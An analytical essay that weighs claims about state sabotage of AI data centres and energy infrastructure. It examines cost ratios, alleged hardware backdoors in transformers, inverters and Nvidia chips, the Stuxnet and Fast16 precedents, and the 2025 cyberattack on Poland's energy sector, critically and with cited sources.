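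The comparison leaves out much more on the attacker's side. The attacker has to choose and study the target, recruit and train people, and get them there. Some attempts will fail. If investigators identify the state responsible, it may face sanctions, expulsions or an attack on its own infrastructure. Let *F* be the cost of preparation, *c* the cost of each attempt, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *q* the chance that it exposes the sponsor, and *R* the loss from exposure. For an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, the expected total cost is *F* + (*c* + *qR*)/*s*.

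Suppose preparation costs $5 million, each attempt costs $20,000 and one attempt in four succeeds. The expected cost of one success is then $5.08 million if exposure costs nothing. If each attempt also has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the sponsor, and exposure costs $100 million, the expected cost rises to $45.08 million.

| Victim's loss | Attacker's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Whole facility, $2 billion | One attempt, $20,000 | 100,000 to 1 |
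| Six months' use, $200 million | One attempt, $20,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Six months' use, $200 million | Preparation and failures too, $5.08 million | 39 to 1 |
| Six months' use, $200 million | Exposure as well, $45.08 million | 4 to 1 |

The numbers in the last two rows are invented, but they show that the price of the attack itself, the only cost in the famous claim, may hardly matter to a government deciding whether to go ahead. In the last row it is less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Exposure is by far the largest item, so sabotage is very cheap only for a state that expects to get away with it. The victim's loss could also be far above $200 million. The brothers think a delay of several months could decide a race to superintelligence, in which case the value of the building would be a poor measure of the attack's effect.

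Edouard Harris would dispute the figure for preparation. He said on the podcast that "a smart person with a bit of time and money" could carry out such an attack, and that a state could therefore use proxies and deny involvement. If so, *F* and *q* are both small. But the only attempt of this kind that the brothers have described seems to have failed. They told TIME that an attack on a component of a similar data centre would have shut the whole site for months if it had worked. They did not say where or when it happened, or who was responsible.

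Outsiders cannot check the $20,000 claim because they don't know which site the team visited or what it would take to repair, and the report redacts the explanation that followed the security chief's "six months at least". That estimate of the outage is plausible, given that the largest AI campuses take nearly two years to build, but it is one person's quick answer, and records of how long data centres took to recover from real strikes are better evidence. On the podcast, the brothers call the weaknesses they found "universal, basically", but one tour and a set of private conversations are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

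The brothers had good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them would help an attacker and people they consulted had asked them not to. Officials with the full version could test the claim, but none has publicly said whether it is right. Two comments reported by TIME don't help to settle whether $20,000 could stop a data centre, because both were about theft. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the independent expert the magazine quoted, was discussing China's ability to steal secrets from AI companies. OpenAI was responding to claims that its security was too weak to prevent theft, which it said appeared outdated.

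One special forces operator told the brothers that "simple and cheap add-ons" would block the least expensive versions of the attack. If that is right, the extreme ratio describes a data centre without these add-ons. Against a data centre that had them, an attacker would need a more expensive method, which would involve more people and equipment for investigators to trace.

This is close to the brothers' own strategy. They do not think anyone can make a data centre impregnable, and Edouard Harris accepts that a cruise missile would get through. They want enough protection to force an attacker into an operation so large that American intelligence would notice it, which would make retaliation credible. In deterrence theory's terms, they would use denial to make punishment possible. They also want the United States to be able to threaten Chinese infrastructure in return. Their strategy conflicts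 with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying exposed.

### Late deliveries as a way to prolong an outage

A damaged data centre stays shut until its owner can get replacement parts. Harris and Harris report that many critical components have waiting lists of several years, and that Chinese companies make most of them and are the only suppliers of some. If the United States seemed close to superintelligence, China could delay American orders. An outage that would have lasted six months might then last nine, at no further risk to whoever caused it.

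Late deliveries could do harm even without an attack, because new data centres need the same equipment. A shortage could hold a country back much as losing future chip supplies would, since chips are of little use without the buildings and power to run them.

The brothers expect China to do this quietly. Delivery times would "lengthen mysteriously", and American buyers would blame high demand, rival bids for rush orders or ordinary shipping trouble. China would also have a motive besides sabotage, because its own AI projects would need the same parts. Within days of the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's large data centre programme, China announced AI investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion at market exchange rates.

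Longer waits for components would be only a weak sign that China is diverting them to itself, though Harris and Harris say they "will be a sign" of it. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is holding parts back. Waits are 90 per cent likely to lengthen if it is, but in a building boom they might be 80 per cent likely to lengthen even if it isn't. Longer waits should then raise the official's estimate only to 22 per cent.

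The official would learn more by comparing customers. Suppose the same factories kept American buyers waiting while they supplied everyone else on time. If that were 60 per cent likely under a policy of withholding parts and 10 per cent likely otherwise, the estimated probability of such a policy should rise from 20 to 60 per cent. It would still be unclear whether China had delayed the repair to slow the American project, which would be sabotage, or only to put its own project first.

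Many delays also have domestic causes. The brothers' energy specialists said that a large new gas-fired power plant takes five to seven years in the United States but could be ready in just over two without permit and supply delays. The brothers suspect that China contributes to these delays too. Former counterintelligence and special operations personnel told them that Chinese entities secretly fund environmental groups to delay construction through lawsuits, mostly without the groups' knowledge. Such litigation would be legal, slow and easy to deny. It would also look the same as a lawsuit by people who object to a power plant for their own reasons, so the accusation needs evidence of the funding, for which the brothers rely on unnamed sources.

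Moving production to the United States or its allies would remove the problem, but Harris and Harris think this would take years. They say the government could meanwhile use special powers to shorten the wait for key components. Those powers would help with equipment already in the country or on order from a willing supplier, but they could not compel a factory in China to deliver.

### The transformer at Sandia

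Parts that arrive on time might have been altered before they left the factory. Harris and Harris write that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers" (a backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device), but the public evidence is too weak to call this known.

The most famous case began in September 2017, when the Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity agency, ordered a large transformer for a substation in Colorado from the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng. The transformer cost nearly $3 million and weighed about 227 tonnes. According to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, the manufacturer shipped it from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, the agency cancelled the manufacturer's plans to deliver and install the transformer. The agency then took it to Sandia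 National Laboratories, a government research centre in New Mexico.

Behr and Vasquez (2020), in *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*, reported that Energy Department officials had become suspicious of the company's equipment and wanted this transformer tested. The agency was diverting its own property, though press accounts called it a seizure. Jim Cai, the manufacturer's representative in North America, said the agency had paid in full and could use the transformer as it liked. He also said his company had delivered more than 7,000 large units worldwide without a cybersecurity incident. The transformer's electronic accessories came from American and British firms on the agency's instructions, so a suspicious device inside it would not necessarily have been Chinese.

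The accusation of tampering became public in May 2020, days after President Trump restricted the use of foreign equipment in the power grid. Joe Weiss, a specialist in industrial control systems, wrote on his blog that an American utility had found hardware backdoors in a Chinese transformer. In *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7* (2020), Conway, Lee and Shearer assessed the claim for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They gave it a credibility score of 0, which means "cannot be determined"; an improbable claim scores 1. They could not test the claim because Weiss had named no source and did not appear to work for the utility.

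They also suggested that unexpected parts in grid equipment may simply be cheap counterfeits that criminals sold to manufacturers. A year before the dispute, E&E News' *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* had described counterfeit and faulty parts as the greater worry with transformers, and said that nobody had yet found a booby-trapped component in any Chinese equipment. Conway and colleagues add that a country caught tampering with its exports would risk the income and influence it gets from them. That is a reason to doubt that China would do it in peacetime, but a weaker one if China were already preparing for a war that would end the trade anyway.

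In July 2021 Latham Saddler, who had been director of intelligence programmes at the National Security Council under Trump, made a stronger accusation. Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* reports an interview in which Saddler said the laboratory had found added hardware. KnowBe4's *Hidden Threats in Our Power Grid* quotes Saddler more fully, as saying that the hardware gave somebody in China the ability "to switch it off". KnowBe4, a security training company, treats the matter as settled. A former official in that job may well have seen the results, so the statement is worth more than an unsourced blog post. But Saddler produced no report, photograph or component that another engineer could examine.

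The manufacturer denied that its equipment contained any backdoor. In Global Times' *Chinese transformer provider clarifies foreign media report* (2020), unnamed insiders called the story one of many American moves against Chinese technology companies. The head of the electricity agency told Vice that details of the transformer were protected infrastructure information. As of 2026, the US government has not published what Sandia found, so the allegation rests on one former official's account.

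The suspicion was expensive whether or not it was justified. About a month after the diversion, the agency signed a $6.1 million contract for substitute equipment, which covered a new transformer for the Colorado substation and two large items for other sites. Public records list Croatia as the place of performance. The agency had to buy a replacement for something it had ordered two years earlier, although no attacker had spent anything to cause this.

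### Unexplained devices in Chinese inverters

Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid, and most come from China. In May 2025 Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese inverters. Two unnamed people said that experts had found undocumented communication devices in some of them. One of the two said that such devices had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

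The sources gave few details and, according to pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, did not disclose how many machines had been examined. That number matters because a careless supplier could explain two odd devices in ten thousand machines, but probably not the same part in half of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) and asked for named sources.

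Confirming that a device exists would not show why it was installed. Manufacturers build inverters to be updated and maintained remotely, so an undocumented radio might be a maintenance feature that someone forgot to list, a leftover from another model or a tool for sabotage. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know what the device could do, whether anyone had ever used it and who had ordered its installation. The US Energy Department acknowledged that it was assessing such risks but, according to BGR's *Hidden Chinese Comms Devices Were Discovered In US Energy Equipment*, made no public statement linking the devices to a coordinated threat. China's embassy in Washington dismissed the story as a smear.

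In December 2025, without waiting for proof of tampering, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for swift action against Chinese-made inverters and other grid equipment, which they called a severe threat to their constituents' safety. European governments are also reconsidering their dependence on Chinese suppliers. In 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid, though a cybersecurity expert it interviewed insisted that the threat was real. The threat could be real even without a known case, and a government may sensibly avoid equipment that a rival could misuse on much less evidence than it would need to accuse the rival of tampering.

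### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chips

China has raised the same suspicion about American equipment. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for Chinese customers, to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

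Neither of the regulator's two grounds is evidence about the H20 itself. The first was that American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips carry technology to track their location. The second was that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly said Nvidia's methods for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature.

It is also unclear how much the regulator alleged. The English text of Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for explanations about security risks. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows the regulator demanding an account of the risks "from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chips, which presupposes that they exist. The regulator had published no proof when CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor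 "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* covered the dispute.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied the allegations and argued that a hidden shut-off mechanism would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who discovered it could use it. The company compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. This is a good argument against building such a mechanism, but as proof that none exists it is no stronger than Jiangsu Huapeng's denial, since both rest only on the seller's word.

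By 12 August 2025 Beijing had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also wants to promote its own chip makers, so the security complaint may have been partly a convenient reason to do so. In February 2026 an American official said that Nvidia had sold none of its more powerful H200 chips to China, two months after Trump decided to allow it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* describes case-by-case American reviews that may account for some of the delay, so the lack of sales does not show how much the fear of backdoors mattered.

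The tracking proposal was still before Congress in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet its requirements. Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

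If Foster's account is right, the Chinese regulator had some reason to think that chip tracking was technically possible. That does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because Nvidia could have been able to build a tracking system without putting one in the H20, and a chip that reports its location is different from one that a foreign government can switch off. But if the bill becomes law, Chinese buyers will know that later chips contain tracking.

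## Stuxnet and the delay of Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and his co-authors base their account of covert sabotage of an AI project on Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant between 2007 and 2010. It is the closest precedent for quietly slowing a rival's strategic technology. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The same process makes fuel for power stations and, if continued further, material for bombs, so other governments could not be sure what the plant was for.

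### A plan to buy time

Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in November 2004 while it negotiated with the European Union. The talks stalled in August 2005, and Iran announced that it would go ahead with enrichment. Stuxnet was already being planned by then, according to Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The developers ran a test in the United States in early 2006, and President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. An insider installed the program at Natanz in autumn 2007. The sponsors had therefore spent at least two years preparing to attack a single plant.

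The attackers wanted to destroy centrifuges gradually rather than all at once, so that Iranian engineers would struggle to explain the losses. This would slow enrichment and allow time to bring Iran back to negotiations. A delay of a few months might be useful if talks were expected to resume, though it would be a poor result for anyone hoping to end the programme.

Stuxnet went undetected for about three years. In 2010 it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash, which led to its discovery.

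Stuxnet was probably part of a wider campaign. In 2026 researchers at the security firms SentinelOne and Symantec described Fast16, a program from 2005 that falsified the results of computer simulations of nuclear explosions so that engineers would think their designs had failed. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, believes the target was Iran, though he cannot exclude other countries. Zetter reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally created Fast16. It is not clear whether its victims noticed it, and no one has measured how much time they lost.

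### The dispute over the delay

International inspectors reported 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond proposed Stuxnet as a possible cause. They had not expected so many failures in so short a time, even though Iran's centrifuges often broke.

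By February 2011 they were more confident. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) quotes them calling the effect "significant", although Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium throughout. In a passage the Iran Times reproduces, they also concluded that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than people commonly think.

The loss may have been serious, according to the same analysis, because Iran had materials for perhaps only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. About 9,000 were installed and ordinary breakdowns had used up another 1,000, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing the machines that Stuxnet destroyed would have used between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

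Others think the attack achieved very little. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's summary of her case, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), the attack revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and after its discovery Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran’s Nuclear Capabilities* quotes Barzashka as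 saying that this happened "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". If foreign governments believed they had more time than they did, the attack may have made them pursue other measures against the programme less urgently.

The growth of the stockpile rules out a long halt, but not a short delay. Between 2008 and 2013 Iran added an average of about 124 kilograms a month. Losing three months of production at that rate would have reduced the 2013 stock by about 370 kilograms, or less than 5 per cent, which is too little to detect in the totals. The totals also do not show how many more centrifuges Iran would have installed without the attack.

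Barzashka's doubts about the damage are therefore easier to accept than her suggestion that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran, which was already expanding the plant and might have improved its security anyway. The inspectors' figures don't support the idea that Stuxnet crippled enrichment. In October 2011 the plant was getting about as much enriched uranium from each kilogram of raw material as it had in summer 2009, before the losses (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011).

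### What each side spent

Estimates of the cost vary even more than estimates of the delay. Ralph Langner, a German researcher who had analysed Stuxnet, said it had probably cost about $10 million to develop and had set Iran back two years, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). He said a war causing the same delay would have cost billions of dollars and killed thousands of people.

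Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimates in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defence. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, she puts the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at less than three months.

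If the attackers spent $300 million, a figure within Slayton's range, and gained three months, each month of delay cost $100 million. On Langner's figures, a month of delay cost about $400,000, or 240 times less.

Much of the difference between the two cost estimates comes from what each researcher counts. Langner's $10 million is for developing the software. Slayton assumes that skilled labour was the main cost for both sides, and that the attackers' greatest expense was intelligence. She argues that breaking into a computer network can be cheap, but that damaging machinery precisely and secretly requires knowledge of the machinery. Engineers often share this knowledge without writing it down, so the attackers needed spies as well as hackers.

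It is reasonable to include the spying in the cost estimate, but hard to say how much of it. As an article from the Council on Foreign Relations explains, an intelligence service supports many national needs at once, so assigning a share of its budget to one operation is partly arbitrary. Slayton presents her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. She also notes that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which also add to the cost. In *Stuxnet*, the security writer Graham Cluley doubts the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant's even higher figure of over $1 billion.

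Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, because it was an enormous operation against an isolated target that was cheap to protect. Slayton replies that, typical or not, the case deserves study because it achieved what many states want to do. Her reply justifies studying Stuxnet, but Valeriano's objection still limits what one can infer from it about easier targets. Slayton herself insists that the balance between attack and defence depends on the particular adversaries and their goals. Other scholars have cited Stuxnet as evidence both that such attacks are easy and that they are hard. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus that cyberspace favours the attacker, though more scholars lean towards that view.

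If Slayton is roughly right, the Stuxnet operation cost perhaps ten times as much as the defence and about 15,000 times as much as the $20,000 strike in the Gladstone report. That strike would be crude and destructive, and the victim would notice it at once, whereas Stuxnet had to do limited damage without anyone realising. Much of the extra money paid for concealment and precision, so a government cannot assume that an operation as secret as Stuxnet would be as cheap as the strike.

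The sponsors may still have thought Stuxnet was worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year, judging partly by the revenue each was willing to give up over it. If the value of a delay is proportional to its length, three months were worth $2.5 billion to the sponsors, about eight times an outlay of $300 million. On Barzashka's account, however, they may have gained nothing for that money. Slayton concludes that leaders probably gave little thought to cost. These figures weaken the claim that sabotage is cheap, but a high cost may not deter a determined rival.

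### Fourteen years of attribution

Iran blamed foreigners within months of the discovery. In late 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had created problems "for a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, considers this admission out of character for such a secretive government. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's atomic energy agency, as saying that "Westerners sent a virus" to the country's nuclear sites, without specifying which Westerners.

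Outside experts suspected the United States and Israel because few other states had the skill and the motive. In January 2011 The New York Times described a large covert operation behind Stuxnet. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* qualified its comments on that article with "if the revelations are true". It dated the attack to June 2009, almost two years after the date Zetter now gives. In 2012, newspapers citing unnamed officials reported that the campaign was codenamed Olympic Games.

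The insider's role became public much later. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported, citing intelligence sources, that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004, and that the AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer by then. In 2024 Huib Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, corrected this account after speaking to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services. It identified the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer with an Iranian wife and business in Iran, who died in a motorcycle accident near his home in Dubai about two years after the sabotage (*Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*, Dutch News, 2024).

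The public learned of Stuxnet's probable sponsors almost at once, but did not learn the name of the person inside the plant until 2024, and the first description of him was wrong. That mistake is a reason for caution about details that rest on anonymous officials. The claim that the United States and Israel were responsible is much stronger, because several groups of journalists reached the same conclusion over more than a decade and it fits the technical evidence. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that neither country has ever acknowledged the operation.

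The Dutch role shows how few people may know about such an operation, even on the sponsors' side. De Volkskrant reported that the AIVD had told neither the Dutch cabinet nor the responsible parliamentary committee, the CIVD, that a Dutch citizen had carried out the sabotage. The legal scholar Voermans told Leiden University (2024) that the mission "could have put us in direct conflict with Iran". Under the rules that the Dutch government set out in 2019, the acts of its intelligence service count as acts of the state, and ministers' ignorance would not have changed that. The committee held an extra meeting with ministers on 18 January 2024 and saw no reason to ask further questions, according to its report for that year, *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*.

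### What deniability bought, and how Iran responded

Iran did not know until 2010 that anyone was attacking Natanz, so for about three years it could not remove the cause of its losses. To keep the attack secret, however, the sponsors had to make the damage gradual enough to look like ordinary trouble, which limited how much delay the operation could cause.

After 2010 most people believed the sponsors were responsible, and the sponsors could only refuse to confirm it. This still helped them, because they did not have to defend the legality of the attack, and Iran could play down the damage without looking as if it had submitted to an open assault. Iran did not retaliate militarily against either country. Deniability may have helped, but Iran was also much weaker than the United States and had good reason to avoid a war even if the sponsors had admitted the attack. Lindsay argues that Stuxnet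 marginally increased the power of strong states over a weaker one, contrary to the popular view that cyberattacks favour the weak.

The United States also preferred a quiet operation because Israel had proposed bombing Natanz, which Slayton notes Washington wanted to prevent. If sabotage persuaded Israel to wait, it was valuable to the Americans even if it broke few centrifuges, but nobody can measure that benefit from the inspectors' reports.

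Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost and continued its programme. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber forces. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) rejects the idea that the attack caused this kind of blowback, arguing that militaries had used cyberattacks since the 1990s and that the development of such attacks was accelerating anyway. Iran would probably have built cyber forces in any case, though an attack on its most prized facility is unlikely to have lowered their priority. In August 2026, Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant. Nothing connects that incident to Stuxnet, but Iran now also carries out cyberattacks.

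The discovery of Stuxnet also helped its sponsors in one way. According to Zetter, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. They would have had to spend time ruling out sabotage whenever something later failed.

In November 2013, Iran and six world powers reached an interim agreement under which Iran froze parts of its programme. Stuxnet probably contributed little to this. By then the stockpile was almost ten times as large as in 2008, and economic sanctions had cost Iran far more than the loss of some centrifuges.

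The delay was temporary, and further delay required new attacks. An explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and another explosion damaged centrifuges there in April 2021, as Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* recounts. Natanz was later bombed openly, so covert sabotage may have postponed open attack but did not remove the need for it.

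### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like Iran's enrichment programme, an AI compute project depends on scarce, specialised machines and on engineers who expect things to break, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault in either. Both technologies also have civilian and military uses, so a rival has to guess at intentions. Fast16 is an even closer parallel than Stuxnet because it targeted computation rather than machinery. SentinelOne's researchers, quoted in Paganini's *Fast16*, call the malware a "harbinger" of sabotage against "ultra expensive high-precision computing workloads of national importance". A training run fits that description, though the researchers' own examples were physics, cryptography and nuclear research.

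AI development moves much faster than Iran's nuclear programme did. A three-month delay mattered little to a programme that had already lasted years, but it could matter a great deal in an AI race where the leader is only six months ahead. This speed also makes a slow operation harder to carry out. Stuxnet's sponsors needed at least two years to prepare, and the largest AI campuses take less than two years to build. By the time a similar operation was ready, the developer might have replaced its chips, rewritten its software or moved its most important work elsewhere. A saboteur would need to be much faster or have an insider who could keep up with the changes.

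AI may also shorten the time before a victim discovers the attack. One of the SentinelOne researchers found a copy of Fast16 in 2019 and spent years trying to work out what it did before he and a colleague identified its purpose using AI. An AI developer has better tools for such an investigation than Iran had in 2007, though its attackers may have them too.

Stuxnet's sponsors could slow Iranian enrichment by attacking one plant, at Natanz, whereas American AI development is spread over many sites and at least a dozen developers. An operation that ruined one company's training run might only put a domestic competitor ahead. The comparison would be closer if the United States ran a single national AI project at one site.

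Private ownership changes the politics of sabotage. Iran's programme belonged to the state, and inspectors had found in 2003 that Iran had not declared everything its treaty obligations required. A data centre usually belongs to a company doing lawful business, often with customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Sabotage would harm those customers too, and their governments would find it easier to justify a response. The attacker and victim might also be more evenly matched than the United States and Iran, which would make retaliation a greater danger. However, a company answers to investors and might abandon a failing project sooner than a government that sees enrichment as a matter of national pride.

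Repair could be easier or harder for an AI developer than it was for Iran. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges from a limited supply of materials, whereas a developer with saved copies of its model might rent other chips and continue. But saved copies help little against hidden damage to the model, which is the nearest equivalent of Stuxnet.

The results of sabotaging an AI project would also be harder to judge. Inspectors regularly visited Natanz and published figures on its centrifuges and uranium, yet experts still disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed Iran by years, by weeks or not at all. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI projects, so a state that sabotaged one would have little way of knowing how much time it had gained. That would make it harder to decide whether to try again or escalate.

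## Poland's power plants and the use of hired arsonists

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 sites in Poland's energy system, so many in one day that the attack was unlikely to be mistaken for a series of accidents. Stuxnet's sponsors, by contrast, had wanted the damage at Natanz to look like ordinary malfunctions. Within about a month, investigators had linked the Polish attack to two different Russian intelligence services. The following autumn, Poland accused Russia of using criminals to set fire to a satellite station. For both the hack and the fire, it was easier to attribute the sabotage to Russia than to establish who had ordered it.

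### The attack of 29 December 2025

Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, investigated the attack and published its findings a month later. According to its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that produces electricity and heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attacks took place during a spell of low temperatures and snowstorms. CERT Polska compares them to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

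The hackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms. The network operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity.

The large heat and power plant came closer to serious harm. The hackers had spent a long time inside its computer network and had stolen sensitive information about its operations. They then tried to permanently destroy the data on its machines, but the plant's security software blocked them. CERT Polska considers the manufacturing company an opportunistic target, unrelated to the others.

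In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on another heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 people. There the hackers did stop machinery, including a steam turbine. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska says nobody had disclosed this incident before, so anyone relying on the evidence available in January would have underestimated the operation. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had, however, spoken that month of attempts against two heat and power plants, according to ASIS's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

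No customers lost electricity or heat, so the attack would not have cut off an AI data centre powered by the Polish grid. If the hackers wanted to cut off supplies, they achieved very little despite long preparation. The defenders deserve much of the credit, since the result could have been far worse if the security software had failed in midwinter.

The attack was still expensive to deal with. The owners had damaged equipment to repair, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the hackers had reached the smaller plant. Until then, its owner could hardly be sure the hackers would not return the same way.

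### FSB or GRU

Tusk said in January that Russian intelligence services might have been involved, but gave no hard evidence. Specialists then reached different conclusions about which service was involved.

The security firm ESET blamed the attack on Sandworm, a hacking group thought to belong to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm* reports that ESET made this attribution "with medium confidence" because the destructive software and the hackers' methods strongly resembled those of earlier Sandworm attacks. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* adds that the attack came almost exactly ten years after Sandworm cut off power to 250,000 people in Ukraine. The anniversary is weak evidence because it may be a coincidence, and another group could have chosen the same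 date.

CERT Polska based its attribution mainly on the computers and network equipment through which the hackers had worked. The communication between these devices largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, and the group's known interest in energy companies also fitted. CERT Polska does not say which service the group belongs to. Other assessments tie it to Center 16, a unit of Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, according to The Hacker News (2026). The same article reports that another security firm, Dragos, had joined ESET in naming a different group with moderate confidence.

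CERT Polska also compared the destructive software with Sandworm's. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* notes some similarity but calls it "too low" to connect the program with earlier ones. Another of the hackers' programs had no distinctive features that could help identify them, and a language model had probably written most of it. If hackers write more of their software this way, investigators will have less of the kind of evidence that ESET used.

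Neither kind of evidence is decisive, because hackers can borrow or take over one another's equipment and can copy or share software. Both identifications could be partly right if one group broke in and another supplied a program. CERT Polska does not rule this out, and says it cannot determine conclusively whether Sandworm took part to any extent. Its chapter gives no confidence level for its identification of Static Tundra, so readers cannot compare its certainty directly with ESET's.

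The disagreement affects confidence in which agency was responsible more than confidence that Russia was. If an analyst gives the FSB a 50 per cent chance of being responsible, the GRU 40 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent (invented figures), the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the attacker was Russian but only 50 per cent sure that it was the FSB. Which service it was does not matter legally, since both are part of the Russian state. However, both identifications depend on earlier research that tied each group to Russia, and a skilled imitator might have misled everyone.

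The public response was also sensible whichever service was responsible. According to SecurityWeek, the authorities suspected a single attacker, and the sabotage alarmed them so much that CERT Polska published technical details and asked other specialists for information.

The answer matters more to companies defending themselves. CERT Polska says nobody had previously described a destructive attack by Static Tundra. If its identification is correct, an energy company that finds this group in its network can no longer assume the hackers came only to spy. A government that wanted to sanction particular officers would also need to know which service they worked for.

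### The fires in Poland and Lithuania

On 23 September 2026, a fire broke out at a Starlink ground station in Wola Krobowska, about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet network, and Ukraine's army relies on it. Polish prosecutors soon said Russia had most probably ordered the attack, though domestic extremists also burn infrastructure in Europe.

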